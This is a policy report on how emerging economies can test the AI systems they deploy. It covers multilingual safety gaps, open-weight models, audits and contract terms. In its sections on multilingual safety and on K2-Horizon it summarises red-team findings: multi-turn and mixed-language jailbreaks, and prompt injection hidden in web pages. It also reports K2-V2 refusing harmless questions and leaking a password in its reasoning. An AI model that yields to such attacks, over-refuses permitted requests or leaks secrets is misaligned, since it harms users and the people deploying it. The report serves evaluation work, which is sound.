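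The institute and its partners can test any model they can download or use through a paid account. They have engineers, a large pool of speakers of Indian languages and access to publicly subsidised computing. India could therefore build a good test of medical advice in Telugu without asking a developer for help. However, India did not take part in the international exercise on AI agents, even though it covered Telugu and Hindi.

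The Indian institute's access to the most advanced models appears to be much weaker. No Indian law lets it demand an unreleased model or inspect a developer's records, and no public agreement appears to give it the kind of early access that Britain has had. The institute advises and does research, but only ministries and other regulators can restrict a service, so it would have to persuade one of them to act on a bad test result. Malaysia was in the reverse position in January, when a regulator had the power to block a product and needed very little testing to justify it.

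### The comparison with medicines and aircraft

Small countries already depend on foreign judgement in other fields and manage well enough. Few of them run their own trials of a new malaria drug or test the wings of an Airbus, yet this is rarely seen as losing control of their hospitals or airports. If foreign approval is good enough for products that can kill people, it is fair to ask why every country should need to do its own testing of AI.

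A medicines regulator that relies on another's assessment still makes its own checks. Under one World Health Organization (WHO) procedure, a manufacturer whose drug has already passed a trusted assessment applies to a national regulator and agrees to let it see the confidential reports. The regulator checks that the product is the same one and considers local conditions, such as whether the tablets can withstand the heat. It aims to decide within 90 days and remains responsible for the decision. After approval, doctors report side effects to a national centre, which forwards the reports to a global database. The regulator can suspend the drug or order the local supplier to recall a batch.

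Aircraft oversight follows a similar pattern. The country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft certifies the design, and other countries accept or review that certificate before their airlines fly the aircraft. The designing country's authority must tell the other countries about safety defects and required repairs, and those countries report faults to it. Each country can ground the aircraft in its own airspace.

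Reliance on foreign regulators has failed in both aviation and medicine when the trusted authority made a mistake. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the work to Boeing, and other countries largely accepted the result. Two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day, and dozens of countries followed before the United States did. European regulators then did their own review before letting it fly again. In 2022 the WHO linked contaminated cough syrups from India to the deaths of about 70 children in The Gambia. Countries could ground the 737 MAX in response to a visible crash, but finding the contamination required a chemical test. The Gambia had no laboratory able to do it, so it had to send samples abroad while children were dying.

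| What reliance needs | Medicines and aircraft | Advanced AI models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A public authority approves the product against published standards | Developers usually decide; US reviews are officially voluntary, and their rules are secret |
| Shared reports | Relying regulators can obtain detailed findings, often in confidence | Institutes and developers share some findings at their discretion |
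| Control of changes | Major changes need new approval | Developers can change or retire a hosted model |
| Reports of harm | Established national and international channels | Legal duties in a few places |
| Withdrawal | National authorities can suspend or ground the product, and makers have recall duties | The EU can order withdrawal; many other governments can only block access or stop using the model |

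The largest gap is the lack of a public approval process. American officials examine models mainly for their ability to help with cyberattacks, and a foreign health ministry cannot see the standard or the result. Semafor contrasts this secrecy with how drugs and cars are approved, but suggests that the government may have little to disclose because nobody has yet developed mature tests. If so, publishing the testing framework would help foreign regulators less than they might hope.

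Shared reports would be easier to arrange. Thurnherr (2025) proposes that the American and British institutes share some categories of information with the international network, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case. They might share methods for measuring a safeguard's strength but withhold instructions for defeating it. Britain also promised in April 2026 to publish best practice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A regulator in a country that relies on foreign models could learn from this advice how to run a test, but it would also need the findings for a particular chatbot's model to make a decision about that chatbot.

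A hosted AI model is easier to recall than a contaminated medicine. Health officials have to search thousands of shops and homes for the bottles, whereas Anthropic could withdraw a model worldwide within hours. But in June the American government decided when to withdraw it, and foreign regulators received neither a warning nor a safety report. A proper recall system would let a regulator in Nairobi report a danger, require the developer to investigate, and share the findings with every other country that uses the model.

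Even an excellent foreign approval would leave some testing to be done locally, because a chatbot's safety can change with the language, whereas most drugs act in much the same way in Kigali as in Boston. A small country could sensibly rely on foreign experts to test for biological weapons and cyberattack risks, since those tests are expensive and their results apply almost everywhere, and reserve its own doctors for testing the chatbot's triage advice.

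## What open-weight and home-built models change

A ministry that runs its triage chatbot on a downloaded open-weight model no longer depends on a foreign developer or government for access to the model. But the ministry's engineers take on most of the responsibility for fixing any faults they find.

### What testers can do with the weights

The simplest benefit is that the model stays fixed, so if the chatbot does worse on the same cases six months later, the cause must be chance or something the ministry changed. Doctors need to test the exact copy that the clinics use, because engineers often compress a model to fit cheaper computers. When MBZUAI, the AI university in Abu Dhabi, compressed one of its small models to roughly a third of its size, the model's average score on seven general benchmarks fell from 73.2% to 66.3%, according to the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026).

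Testers with the weights can also test the model separately from the filters around it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief, says nobody yet knows whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the filters or both. Ordinary API users usually see only the combined result, while testers with the weights can run the model alone, add a filter and compare the answers.

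Inspecting a model's internals can help explain a failure. A model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, which researchers compare to see which prompts it treats as similar. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports such a comparison for languages with little digital text. The lists for harmful prompts in one language resembled each other, whether the prompts were literal translations or reworded for the local culture, but they had only a weak connection to the patterns that English safety training had produced. This correlation does not prove that the weak connection causes unsafe answers.

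### Safety gaps between languages

Local testing and repair matter because researchers have done most safety work in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a large and growing gap between English and other languages, even major ones.

The gap is also wide in the data developers use to train and test models. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets for Hausa, Swahili and French. They looked for original rather than translated material on six kinds of harm, and found it for four kinds in French, four in Swahili and two in Hausa. Neither African language had original material on self-harm or sexual content, and they found no Hausa data on self-harm even in translation. People often speak about suicide indirectly,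 so a chatbot tested only on translated English phrases could miss a Hausa speaker's plea for help.

Headline figures can hide these gaps. One project translated safety policies into Swahili and Hausa by the same method and set a minimum quality score of 70. The Swahili text scored 93.3 and the Hausa text 66.4, but the project released both. Another dataset's paper describes 986 Hausa items, but users could download only 300. A single person assessed each language in each dataset, so some of Onuoha and colleagues' judgments are open to dispute, but anyone can check the number of files.

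Models behave less safely in these languages, though the gap varies a lot with the test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a trial of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with 100 harmful requests in six languages. Requests for copyrighted song lyrics were useless for the comparison because the model could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics even when it did not refuse. On the other 75 requests, it gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, for a total of 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across those five languages. With only 75 requests, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

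Developers have closed part of the gap. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which about 83% of Swahili attempts to get around a model's safeguards produced unsafe answers. A 2026 retest found that newer models mostly resist a single translated request. But when the attacker spread the request over several messages, the models still gave harmful answers in roughly 42% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and language. A ministry that tests its chatbot with one message at a time would miss this weakness.

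### Cheap repairs

In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) draw on four of their own studies to propose repairs for teams that cannot afford to retrain a whole model. In one study, researchers looked for the attention heads (parts of a model that determine how much weight each word gets) most responsible for harmful answers in each language. They adjusted only those heads, changing about 3% of the model's parameters. Safety improved in all ten languages tested, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, with little loss of general ability.

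Another repair addresses requests that mix languages. Many people in India switch between Hindi and English within a sentence, and this can get harmful requests past a model's safeguards. Attacks succeeded about 9% of the time in plain English and 69% in mixed language, with rates above 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. In mixed language, the model gave less weight to words such as "violence" and more to the harmless words around them. Correcting this recovered about 80% of the lost safety, which implies that about 21% of the attacks would still succeed, more than twice the English rate.

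The team also trained models on the answers that people from different cultures said they preferred. The models then gave substantially fewer culturally harmful answers, and often answered the questions better. Correcting facts was harder, because when researchers edited a fact in English, the correction often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. An engineer who fixes a wrong dose in the English version of a clinic's chatbot therefore has to check that Tamil speakers also get the corrected dose.

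These results are promising, but the researchers who invented the methods also tested them. In a larger project, safety training cut harmful outputs from Aya, an open multilingual model, by 78% to 89%, according to *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025). A ministry that uses a model through an API can add instructions and filters, and some developers let customers train a hosted model further, but the ministry cannot choose which attention heads to adjust.

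### What open weights cost

No one else is obliged to fix a model that a ministry has downloaded. Many developers use standard open-source licences that exclude liability, as MBZUAI does for its K2-Horizon models. If a patient gets advice from such a model to take ten times the right dose, the ministry can report the fault, but it may have no contract that obliges the developer to act. The developer might publish a better version without knowing who still uses the old one, and it cannot recall copies from criminals.

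Adapting a model can also damage its safeguards by accident. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training on harmless, widely used datasets could make both Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo more willing to answer harmful requests. Engineers who train a model on national treatment guidelines should therefore repeat the safety tests as well as the medical ones.

Computing costs push poor ministries towards small models. The largest K2-Horizon model takes up 758 gigabytes, while the second smallest takes up 10 and can run on a good personal computer. The two smallest models still refuse most openly harmful requests, but they do much worse at recognising physical dangers, getting facts right and not simply agreeing with the user, all of which a triage chatbot needs to do.

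### MBZUAI's Arabic safety dataset

A local team can also decide what counts as harm, and MBZUAI's Arabic work shows how hard that is. For *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*, Ashraf, Wang and colleagues (2024) translated 2,726 questions from a Chinese safety dataset and replaced Chinese people, places and events with Arab ones. The questions cover misinformation, unhealthy reliance on chatbots, malicious use, discrimination and toxic language, and leaks of private information.

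A native Arabic speaker then drafted 1,024 questions for a new category on regional sensitivities, which covers politics, human rights, disputed history, economic policy, regional issues and culture. The team rewrote each question in an indirect form that hides the risk. They also wrote a harmless version that keeps the sensitive words, to identify models that refuse too readily. The regional category has 3,073 questions, and the whole dataset has 5,799.

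On divisive topics, the team judged every answer from both a government and an opposition perspective. One question asked whether Lebanon's government ignores corruption for personal gain. Jais, the Arabic model that MBZUAI helped build, denied it, and the team rated that answer safe from the government's perspective and unsafe from the opposition's. An indirect version of the question led Jais to give examples of corruption, and the team rated this second answer the other way round.

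The team tested five models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the share of answers judged harmful.

| Model | General risks | Regional, government view | Regional, opposition view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 14.5% | 54.9% | 33.5% |
| Jais 30B (Inception and MBZUAI) | 17.7% | 58.2% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2 7B (Alibaba) | 23.1% | 56.0% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 32.5% | 77.5% | 53.1% |
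| AceGPT 7B (Chinese and Saudi researchers) | 35.3% | 62.7% | 40.0% |

Indirect questions produced harmful answers most often. Ashraf and colleagues contrast their overall harmful-answer rates of 25% to 56% with rates below 4% in English and Chinese tests. Much of that difference probably comes from the regional questions, because their grading standards are easy to fail. But even the rates for general risks are much higher than 4%.

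The ranking is less reliable than it appears in the table. GPT-4o judged its own answers and came first. In a check of 300 Arabic answers, GPT-4o caught about 74% of the answers a human considered unsafe, but the human agreed with only 55% of its "unsafe" verdicts. That check covered five of the six risk areas and probably left out the regional one. Jais also had an advantage because the team tested it through its public website, which has extra filters.

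The government standard raises a more serious problem, because a chatbot can fail it by accurately describing official corruption. The opposition standard can produce equally odd results. When the team asked how Lebanon could fight corruption, Jais offered constructive suggestions, and the judge rated the answer unsafe by the opposition standard. Publishing both sets of results makes the political choice between the standards visible. A ministry that used only the government standard could report that its chatbot had become safer when the chatbot had merely stopped discussing corruption.

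Other teams have since built Arabic tests. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026) presents 801 prompts written or selected by hand and reports a trial on seven models, including Jais, Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and Qatar's Fanar. *SalamahBench* (2026) compares safety across dialects, which MBZUAI's team acknowledged its own dataset might not fully capture.

### K2 Think V2 and its successor

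MBZUAI has both adapted a foreign model and built its own. The first K2 Think was an adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen, and outside testers jailbroke it within hours. *K2-Think* (2025) reports an overall safety score of 0.75 out of 1 and a weakness to indirect attacks. In January 2026 MBZUAI, G42 and the American chip company Cerebras released K2 Think V2, which uses MBZUAI's own base model, K2-V2. MBZUAI (2026) called it "fully sovereign" and published everything from the training data to the evaluations.

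K2 Think V2 is only partly "sovereign." *K2-V2* (2025) reports that MBZUAI used open-weight models from Alibaba and OpenAI to write solutions to more than 250 million mathematical problems as training data for K2-V2. MBZUAI also trained the model on American chips. It can keep using K2 Think V2 whatever those suppliers do, but it would need chips and good data to build the next model.

MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* says the model was tested before release on how well it refused harmful requests and resisted manipulation. The report on the base model, K2-V2, gives detailed results. K2-V2 responded as the testers wanted to 86.4% of 14,700 prompts from 72 datasets, and it was safe more than 95% of the time on most types of risk. Its biggest weakness was excessive caution, and it scored only 0.11 on a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. It also scored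 low on some attempts to get around its safeguards, and it sometimes kept a password out of its answer but revealed it in its written reasoning. K2 Think V2 had further training after these tests, so the scores are only a rough guide to how it behaves.

In November 2026 MBZUAI followed it with K2-Horizon, a family of six open models. The largest had the same average safety score in chat as K2-V2, 0.901, but it answered more of the harmless questions and was easier to trick. MBZUAI also wrote tests about the UAE. On 200 harmful requests involving Emirati institutions, royals or infrastructure, K2-Horizon refused 199, while two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each refused 192. Local knowledge probably helped, but seven extra refusals are a small gain for a home-built model.

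K2-Horizon was less safe when it worked as an agent, using a browser, files and other tools. It avoided giving useful help in 58.3% of 254 malicious tasks, compared with 71.6% for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. In 40 of these tasks, the testers hid harmful instructions in material the agent read, such as a web page, and K2-Horizon gave harmful help in 25 of them. The K2 Team concluded that the results do not support unattended use of any model in the family. The team did not test whether the models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which is a serious omission because nobody can recall the weights.

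### Three routes compared

| Route | Who can test | Who can repair | Who answers for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign API | Any customer, within the terms of service; the developer controls access to the internals | The developer; the ministry can change only instructions and filters, and sometimes order extra training | The ministry answers to patients, and the contract decides what the supplier owes |
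| Adapted foreign open-weight model | Anyone with suitable computers | Anyone with suitable engineers | Mainly whoever adapts and deploys it |
| Home-built model | The developer, and everyone else if it publishes the weights | The developer, and others if they have the weights | The developer and the ministry, under domestic law |

An API is the easiest choice for a ministry with few engineers, and the supplier may fix serious faults quickly. Adapting an open-weight model makes more sense for a country that has engineers but not the money to train a large model. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and may avoid subjects that Beijing censors, but testers can check for this, and Beijing cannot withdraw copies that people already have.

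AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, adapts foreign models for Southeast Asian languages and releases them as SEA-LION. Singapore is too rich to count as an emerging economy here, but many of the languages are those of its poorer neighbours. Versions of SEA-LION have used models from Google, Meta and, since late 2025, Alibaba. On the model cards for the third generation, AI Singapore warned that it had not aligned the models for safety, told users to do their own safety training, and disclaimed liability. Its public benchmark, SEA-HELM, includes a safety section that measures how well a model recognises toxic text, but a model could score well on that section and still help someone commit fraud. Any ministry that deployed a third-generation model would have had to do most of the safety work itself.

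### Does a home-built model bring oversight?

A government that backs its own model gains people who know how it works, but those people may not be free to judge it. MBZUAI's researchers are plainly skilled, and they have been fairly candid. They reported a score of 0.11 and warned against letting their newest models work unattended, which a developer concerned only with publicity would hardly have done. But the university that wanted to release the models also chose the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The safety chapters of its reports do not mention an outside body that reviewed the findings or could have delayed a release.

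Publishing the weights makes up for some of this, because critics can repeat the tests without asking MBZUAI, though not all of them exactly. The K2 Team used OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Terra to judge the chat answers, so the same test will become impossible if OpenAI retires that model. One of the UAE tests also uses a private collection of facts about the country's leaders. Even so, a tester in Nairobi can examine K2-Horizon about as freely as one in Abu Dhabi. Testers would lose this freedom with MBZUAI's next model if its weights were closed.

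A home-built model gives a country's authorities more legal power, because they can demand the developer's records or order it to repair a fault without involving a foreign government. But officials may be reluctant to use that power against a project the state has paid for, such as Humain in Saudi Arabia.

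## Why independent evaluation stays rare and which terms would change that

People in emerging economies rarely evaluate the AI systems their governments and hospitals use, even where a test would be cheap and need nobody's permission. They may lack the skill, they may lack control over the tests and the models, or nobody may be paying them to do it.

Each explanation predicts something different. If skill is the problem, countries with many AI engineers should already do plenty of independent evaluation, and training courses should produce more of it elsewhere. If control is the problem, there should be capable teams that stop work when a provider ends their access, or that study questions someone else chose. If the problem is a lack of paid demand, evaluations should appear wherever someone commissions and funds them, even in poor countries, and should be rare elsewhere, however good the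 local engineers are.

A lack of skill doesn't seem to fully explain why independent evaluation is rare. People in the UAE built a respectable medical benchmark, yet no public body is known to have asked them to test a chatbot. The twelve African projects fit the control explanation better, since most teams that designed their own tests of models relied on resources a company could withdraw. But a study of existing evaluations can't show why so few exist.

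### The case for missing demand

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue that the main problem is money. They work for Eticas, which audits AI systems. They looked for external audits of AI systems in use across the Global South (Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia) and found fewer than twenty published in ten years, or ten to fifteen by the strictest definition. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

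In published cases, outsiders have found problems with AI systems but have not always gained access. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires examined a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta and found contaminated training data. In the city of Buenos Aires, court-ordered experts examined a facial recognition system that the authorities could legally use only to look for listed fugitives. It had been used to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and a judge declared it unconstitutional. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International tried to audit software that matches people's records across databases, but was refused access and published its method and human rights findings instead.

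Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that funders spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development, most of it through about a dozen institutions. As far as they know, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. Brazil's national AI plan allocates less than 0.5% of its roughly $4.25 billion to oversight and governance. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think people will learn to evaluate AI once someone regularly pays them to do it.

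### Robot Laura and the child-welfare audit

Two audits by Eticas support this view, because a funder requested each one. One concerned Robot Laura, which predicts which hospital patients in Brazil are about to get worse. It uses a patient's last five sets of vital signs, such as oxygen level and blood pressure, and alerts staff if the risk is high. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit and published it in full.

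Eticas compared the system's predictions with what happened to patients in 2,874 records from one hospital. The system predicted death about twice as often as it occurred. For example, it predicted that 31.2% of men would die, and 17.4% did. This was deliberate, because a patient can die if the system misses the danger, while a false alarm only takes up some of a nurse's time. But the system was less reliable for younger women in both respects. When it predicted that a patient aged 18 to 39 would die, it was right for 68% of the men and only 39% of the women. It also missed dying women of that age about 1.4 times as often as dying patients in the comparison group. These figures are rough because one hospital has few dying patients under 40. Eticas recommended warning hospital staff about the problem and recalibrating the system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say the audit informed the company,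 but they don't name any change that resulted.

The other audit examined a model that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for their risk of harm. Every month, it suggests alerts for the 5% with the highest scores. Its developers advertised a score of 0.94 for how well the model ranks children. This means that if one compares a random child whom the authorities later separated from their family with a random child whom they did not, the model scores the separated child higher 94% of the time. A caseworker could easily misread this as meaning that the model is right 94% of the time.

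At the alert threshold, the model identified only 73% of the children who were later separated. About 3 in 1,000 children are separated, so among 100,000 children there would be 300 separations and 5,000 alerts. The model would identify 219 of the 300 and miss 81. The other 4,781 alerts, about 96% of the total, would concern children who were not separated. Some may still have needed help, because separation is a poor measure of harm. According to the auditors, the developers chose separation because the model could predict it better than the alternatives.

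The audit also found that the model scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data included no one of those ages. Indigenous children got higher scores, even though the developers had left out indigenous status to prevent discrimination. Eticas delivered its report to the commissioning institutions in March 2020, and they never released it.

### The thirteen assessments with GIZ

Between 2022 and 2026 Eticas also did thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with GIZ, the German development agency. The systems included a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a tool that estimates coffee harvests from photographs in Uganda. The teams shared their code, data and models voluntarily, and Eticas found something to fix in every system. Many of the fixes were easy because the projects were at an early stage. The coffee team, for example, needed to include more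 women in its training data and remove farmers' identities before releasing it.

A platform that gives farming advice in Kenya and India had more serious gaps. Its developers had worked hard to base its answers on reliable sources, but they had no plan for responding to AI incidents and no organised defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads.

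These assessments suggest that small teams with modest budgets can do this work, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't publish the costs. The developers gained nothing commercially from cooperating. Even fixing every problem earned them no certificate or advantage in winning contracts, so they had little reason to continue once the assessors left.

### How far the evidence supports it

Eticas sells audits and would benefit if funders had to buy them. Galdon Clavell also heads an international association of algorithmic auditors. She and Magaard disclose both facts. Readers cannot check the child-welfare findings because the report and the country's name are confidential. Before the audit, Eticas had publicly warned that the model would mainly detect poverty, and the audit confirmed this. The warning may have been right, but another auditor should repeat the work.

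The count also depends on what qualifies as an audit. A university laboratory in Chile has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models, but published only summaries. Including those and the thirteen GIZ assessments would bring the total above thirty, which is still tiny for five regions. The paper has no equivalent count for rich countries, so it is hard to say how much worse the Global South does. The researchers who listed the 234 Latin American algorithms often couldn't tell whether they were still in use, and many may not be.

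Rich countries often don't require testing either. Boechat (2026) reports in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* that 83% of members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have a body responsible for AI in government, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment. A legal requirement also doesn't guarantee that audits happen. New York City required employers to publish yearly bias audits of their hiring software, and fewer than 5% of the employers covered did so. Demand for audits therefore has to come from someone who will notice when one is missing and can act on it, such as a funder that can withhold its next payment.

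An institution ordered and paid for the child-welfare audit, and skilled auditors carried it out with good access to the data, but the public learned nothing for six years because the auditors did not control publication. In Telangana, Amnesty had the money and the skill but no access to the system. Lack of demand therefore best explains why so few evaluations start, but much of what goes wrong afterwards happens because evaluators don't control access or publication. Money alone would not create local skill, because a funder in a hurry may hire a foreign auditor such as Eticas.

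### Barriers that money alone would not remove

*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 brief by Dias for the Partnership on AI, lists a broader set of obstacles. ("Assurance" means assessing whether an AI system deserves trust and telling others the result.) Dias interviewed 20 people who evaluate AI in Asia, Latin America and Africa, and many named computing power as a major obstacle. One large American benchmark of 30 models cost $38,001 in API fees and took about 19,500 hours on graphics processors. That is a lot of money for a university in Kampala, but a health ministry would need a far smaller test.

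Dias also found little demand and a shortage of skills, which emigration makes worse. One interviewee said that the companies that evaluate their AI mostly have foreign clients and are responding to laws such as the EU's AI Act. This supports Galdon Clavell and Magaard, but not independently, because Galdon Clavell advised on the brief. Employees of Microsoft and other technology companies also advised on it.

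Some other barriers are legal and political. A Kenyan research organisation, AICE Africa, used expensive cryptographic methods to test AI because it saw no other way to comply with data protection law. Governments dealing with hunger or violence may give AI testing low priority. Small countries may also fear retaliation. The United States threatened tariffs over the EU's AI rules, and a country that depends on foreign aid would be less able to resist such threats. That is one reason to start with contracts and grants, which a company signs voluntarily, before trying to pass a law.

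### Five terms for contracts and grants

The most basic term is multi-year access that the provider cannot end at will. Adan and colleagues list the terms on which nine companies and funders support researchers. Amazon's research credits run in 12-month cycles, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes last for one project. The Hewlett Foundation, which doesn't sell AI, can give grants for several years.

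Evaluators also need the right to publish, as AEF-1 recommends for any single evaluation. The contract has to settle this before anyone knows the results, because afterwards somebody may have a reason to hide them. Medicine set a precedent in 2005, when journals began to refuse trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Before registration became mandatory, 57% of large publicly funded heart trials in the United States reported a benefit, compared with 8% afterwards. Other things also changed in those years, but the drop suggests that researchers had often been choosing which results to report.

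Local evaluators should lead at least one line of testing. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant in a joint exercise take charge of one type of harm, including how to measure and score it. Kenya had only part of this role in the exercise on AI agents, where it wrote fraud tasks but didn't set the scoring. Adan and colleagues also propose checking automated judges separately in each language and letting participants keep using the data and tools they helped build.

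Test sets should work on any company's model. Otherwise a ministry has to build new ones when it changes supplier, and it cannot compare suppliers before choosing one. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry about this in the Gates Foundation's programme with Anthropic, where many health and education services could end up running on one company's model and being tested against benchmarks that the same company developed.

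Finally, funders can make evaluation a condition of their grants. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want the amount of testing to depend on how much power a system has over people, and they want project budgets to include the cost of testing. If funders set aside 1% of the $350 million to $600 million they spend each year, they would have $3.5 million to $6 million. At an assumed $50,000 each, that would pay for 70 to 120 evaluations a year, several times the number Eticas found in a decade.

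### A capacity-building clause, rewritten

A typical clause in an agreement between an AI company and a health ministry might read: "The Company will support capacity building and the responsible use of AI in the health sector through training, technical assistance and usage credits." The company could satisfy it with two workshops and some free accounts. If a foundation also pays for part of the programme, the three parties could sign this instead:

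1. For five years, the Company will give an evaluation team at the national university free access to every model it supplies to the health service, up to 200,000 questions a year. It may suspend access only if the law requires this or the team misuses the account, and it must explain why in writing. Publishing a critical result is not misuse.
2. The Company will announce any change to a model 30 days in advance and keep the old version available for 90 days after the change.
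3. The team will lead all testing of medical advice in the national languages. It will decide which errors count as harmful, write the cases and set the scoring rules.
4. The team may publish its methods and results without the approval of the Company, the Ministry or the Foundation. All three may comment for 30 days first. The Company may ask the team to withhold details that would help someone misuse the model, for up to 90 days.
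5. The team will own its test cases and may use them on any supplier's model. The Company will not train its models on them.
6. The Foundation will spend 5% of its grant on the team. It will make each yearly payment for the chatbot only after the team has published that year's results.
7. If the chatbot makes more dangerous errors than the limit the Ministry set before the test, the Ministry may suspend it without penalty.

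The fourth item names the ministry and the foundation because the institutions that ordered the child-welfare audit also kept it secret. The sixth item gives the team some power over the project, but it could harm patients if a late report held up money for a service they need, so the parties might allow a few months' grace. Training can stay in the agreement, but part of it should have the company's own testers work with the university team on the team's first test.

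A government that pays nothing for a service may find these terms hard to win. It could start with the right to publish and ownership of the test cases, which cost the company almost nothing, and ask for the longer access when the agreement is up for renewal. The request would be stronger if several governments made it. In a submission to the UN's dialogue on AI governance, the Global South Alliance (GSA, 2026) asked for ways to let people in these countries evaluate AI before anyone deploys it in health, education, policing or welfare.

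### What companies might object

Confidentiality is a weak objection to most of this clause, because the team sends questions and reads answers, as any customer does, and learns nothing about how the company built the model. A request for the company's own usage records could run into an American privacy law. As Dias explains, the law forbids US companies from giving foreign authorities people's private communications, even anonymised, unless the two countries have a suitable agreement. The ministry could avoid this problem by keeping its own records of what patients ask and what the chatbot answers.

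Companies have a better case on security. They could reasonably refuse to give a new team a model without its safeguards, or to let it publish a working method for getting dangerous instructions out of the model. The 90-day delay addresses the publication risk, and a team that tests advice on malaria doesn't need the unprotected model. But a company could use security as an excuse to keep out testers it finds inconvenient. Pakistan raised a similar worry when it supported slowing down advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).

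The first item has a legal exception because no company can promise access that its own government forbids. After an order like the one in June 2026, the team would lose access to the model but keep its test cases, and could try them the same week on another supplier's model or an open-weight one. The contract could also require the company to tell the ministry immediately and share whatever safety information the law allows.

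Natasha Crampton, who leads Microsoft's work on responsible AI, has publicly raised cost as an objection. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records that, at the network's launch, she praised careful evaluations by local communities but asked how anyone could repeat them for thousands of languages. She added that a single test before release is not enough. This is a real difficulty for a company with customers everywhere, but one ministry's test is much cheaper. If each question and answer came to 1,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $10, the 200,000 questions in the clause would cost the company at most $2,000 a year. Keeping old versions running would probably cost more, so a company might reasonably offer to do so for 60 days instead of 90.

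Companies may also fear bad publicity from a badly designed test. They can point out mistakes during the 30-day comment period, but they can't check the scoring properly if all the cases stay secret. The team could show them a random sample of the cases and then replace those cases in the next test.

Amir Banifatemi, who holds a post similar to Crampton's at the technology company Cognizant, said more bluntly at the same event that "there is no penalty of not being safe." He expected companies to give safety too little attention until that changed. The sixth and seventh items would create a small penalty, because the company could lose a customer.

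### Pooling effort among countries

Many countries are too small or too poor to employ a full team of testers. If six testers cost $50,000 a year each, ten countries could share the team for $30,000 a year each. Research organisations are attempting this kind of cooperation through the Global South network, launched at India's AI summit in February 2026. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, ITS Rio in Brazil and the Global Center on AI Governance, where Alayande works.

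They announced five projects: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, public procurement guidelines, better evaluation methods, and tests of whether AI tools serve doctors well. The procurement guidelines may matter most, because they could put terms like those above into many governments' contracts at once. In May the network also announced a Global South AI Safety Report, which it hopes to publish before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026).

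Neighbouring countries can share a lot of knowledge about how chatbots fail. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation told the launch event that a pregnant woman in Malawi whose waters have broken may use words that literally mean "I have thrown away water". A triage chatbot that translates this word for word could tell her to stay at home. Doctors in Zambia or Mozambique who hear of that case can look for similar phrases in their own languages. But they can't just copy a test written for Malawi, because language varies too much from place to place. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub pointed out that even Kiswahili differs between Nairobi and Mombasa.

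Computers are easier to share. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) describes South Africa's public supercomputing centre, which also serves researchers from other countries in southern Africa. A team from a smaller neighbour could use such a centre to test open-weight models. Sharma and Munga also expect countries that buy together to bargain better with technology companies.

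Earlier cooperation of this kind had mixed results. Brazil's agricultural research agency took farming methods from the Brazilian savannah to several African countries. The methods raised output in some regions but sometimes damaged the soil and strained water supplies. Farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia then developed versions that needed less water. An Indian programme that linked African universities and hospitals to Indian ones suffered from delays and confusion about who was responsible for what. Sharma and Munga conclude that countries need their own money and skilled people to benefit, and that cooperation without domestic funding can deepen dependence.

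The network could repeat some of these problems. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, noted that several AI safety networks were starting at about the same time and asked them to coordinate. The Indian summit also produced a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, which Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) lists among several voluntary initiatives. The UN Secretary-General was due to co-host another summit in Barbados in November, on countries' capacity to deal with AI risks, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Experts who attend all of these meetings have less time for testing.

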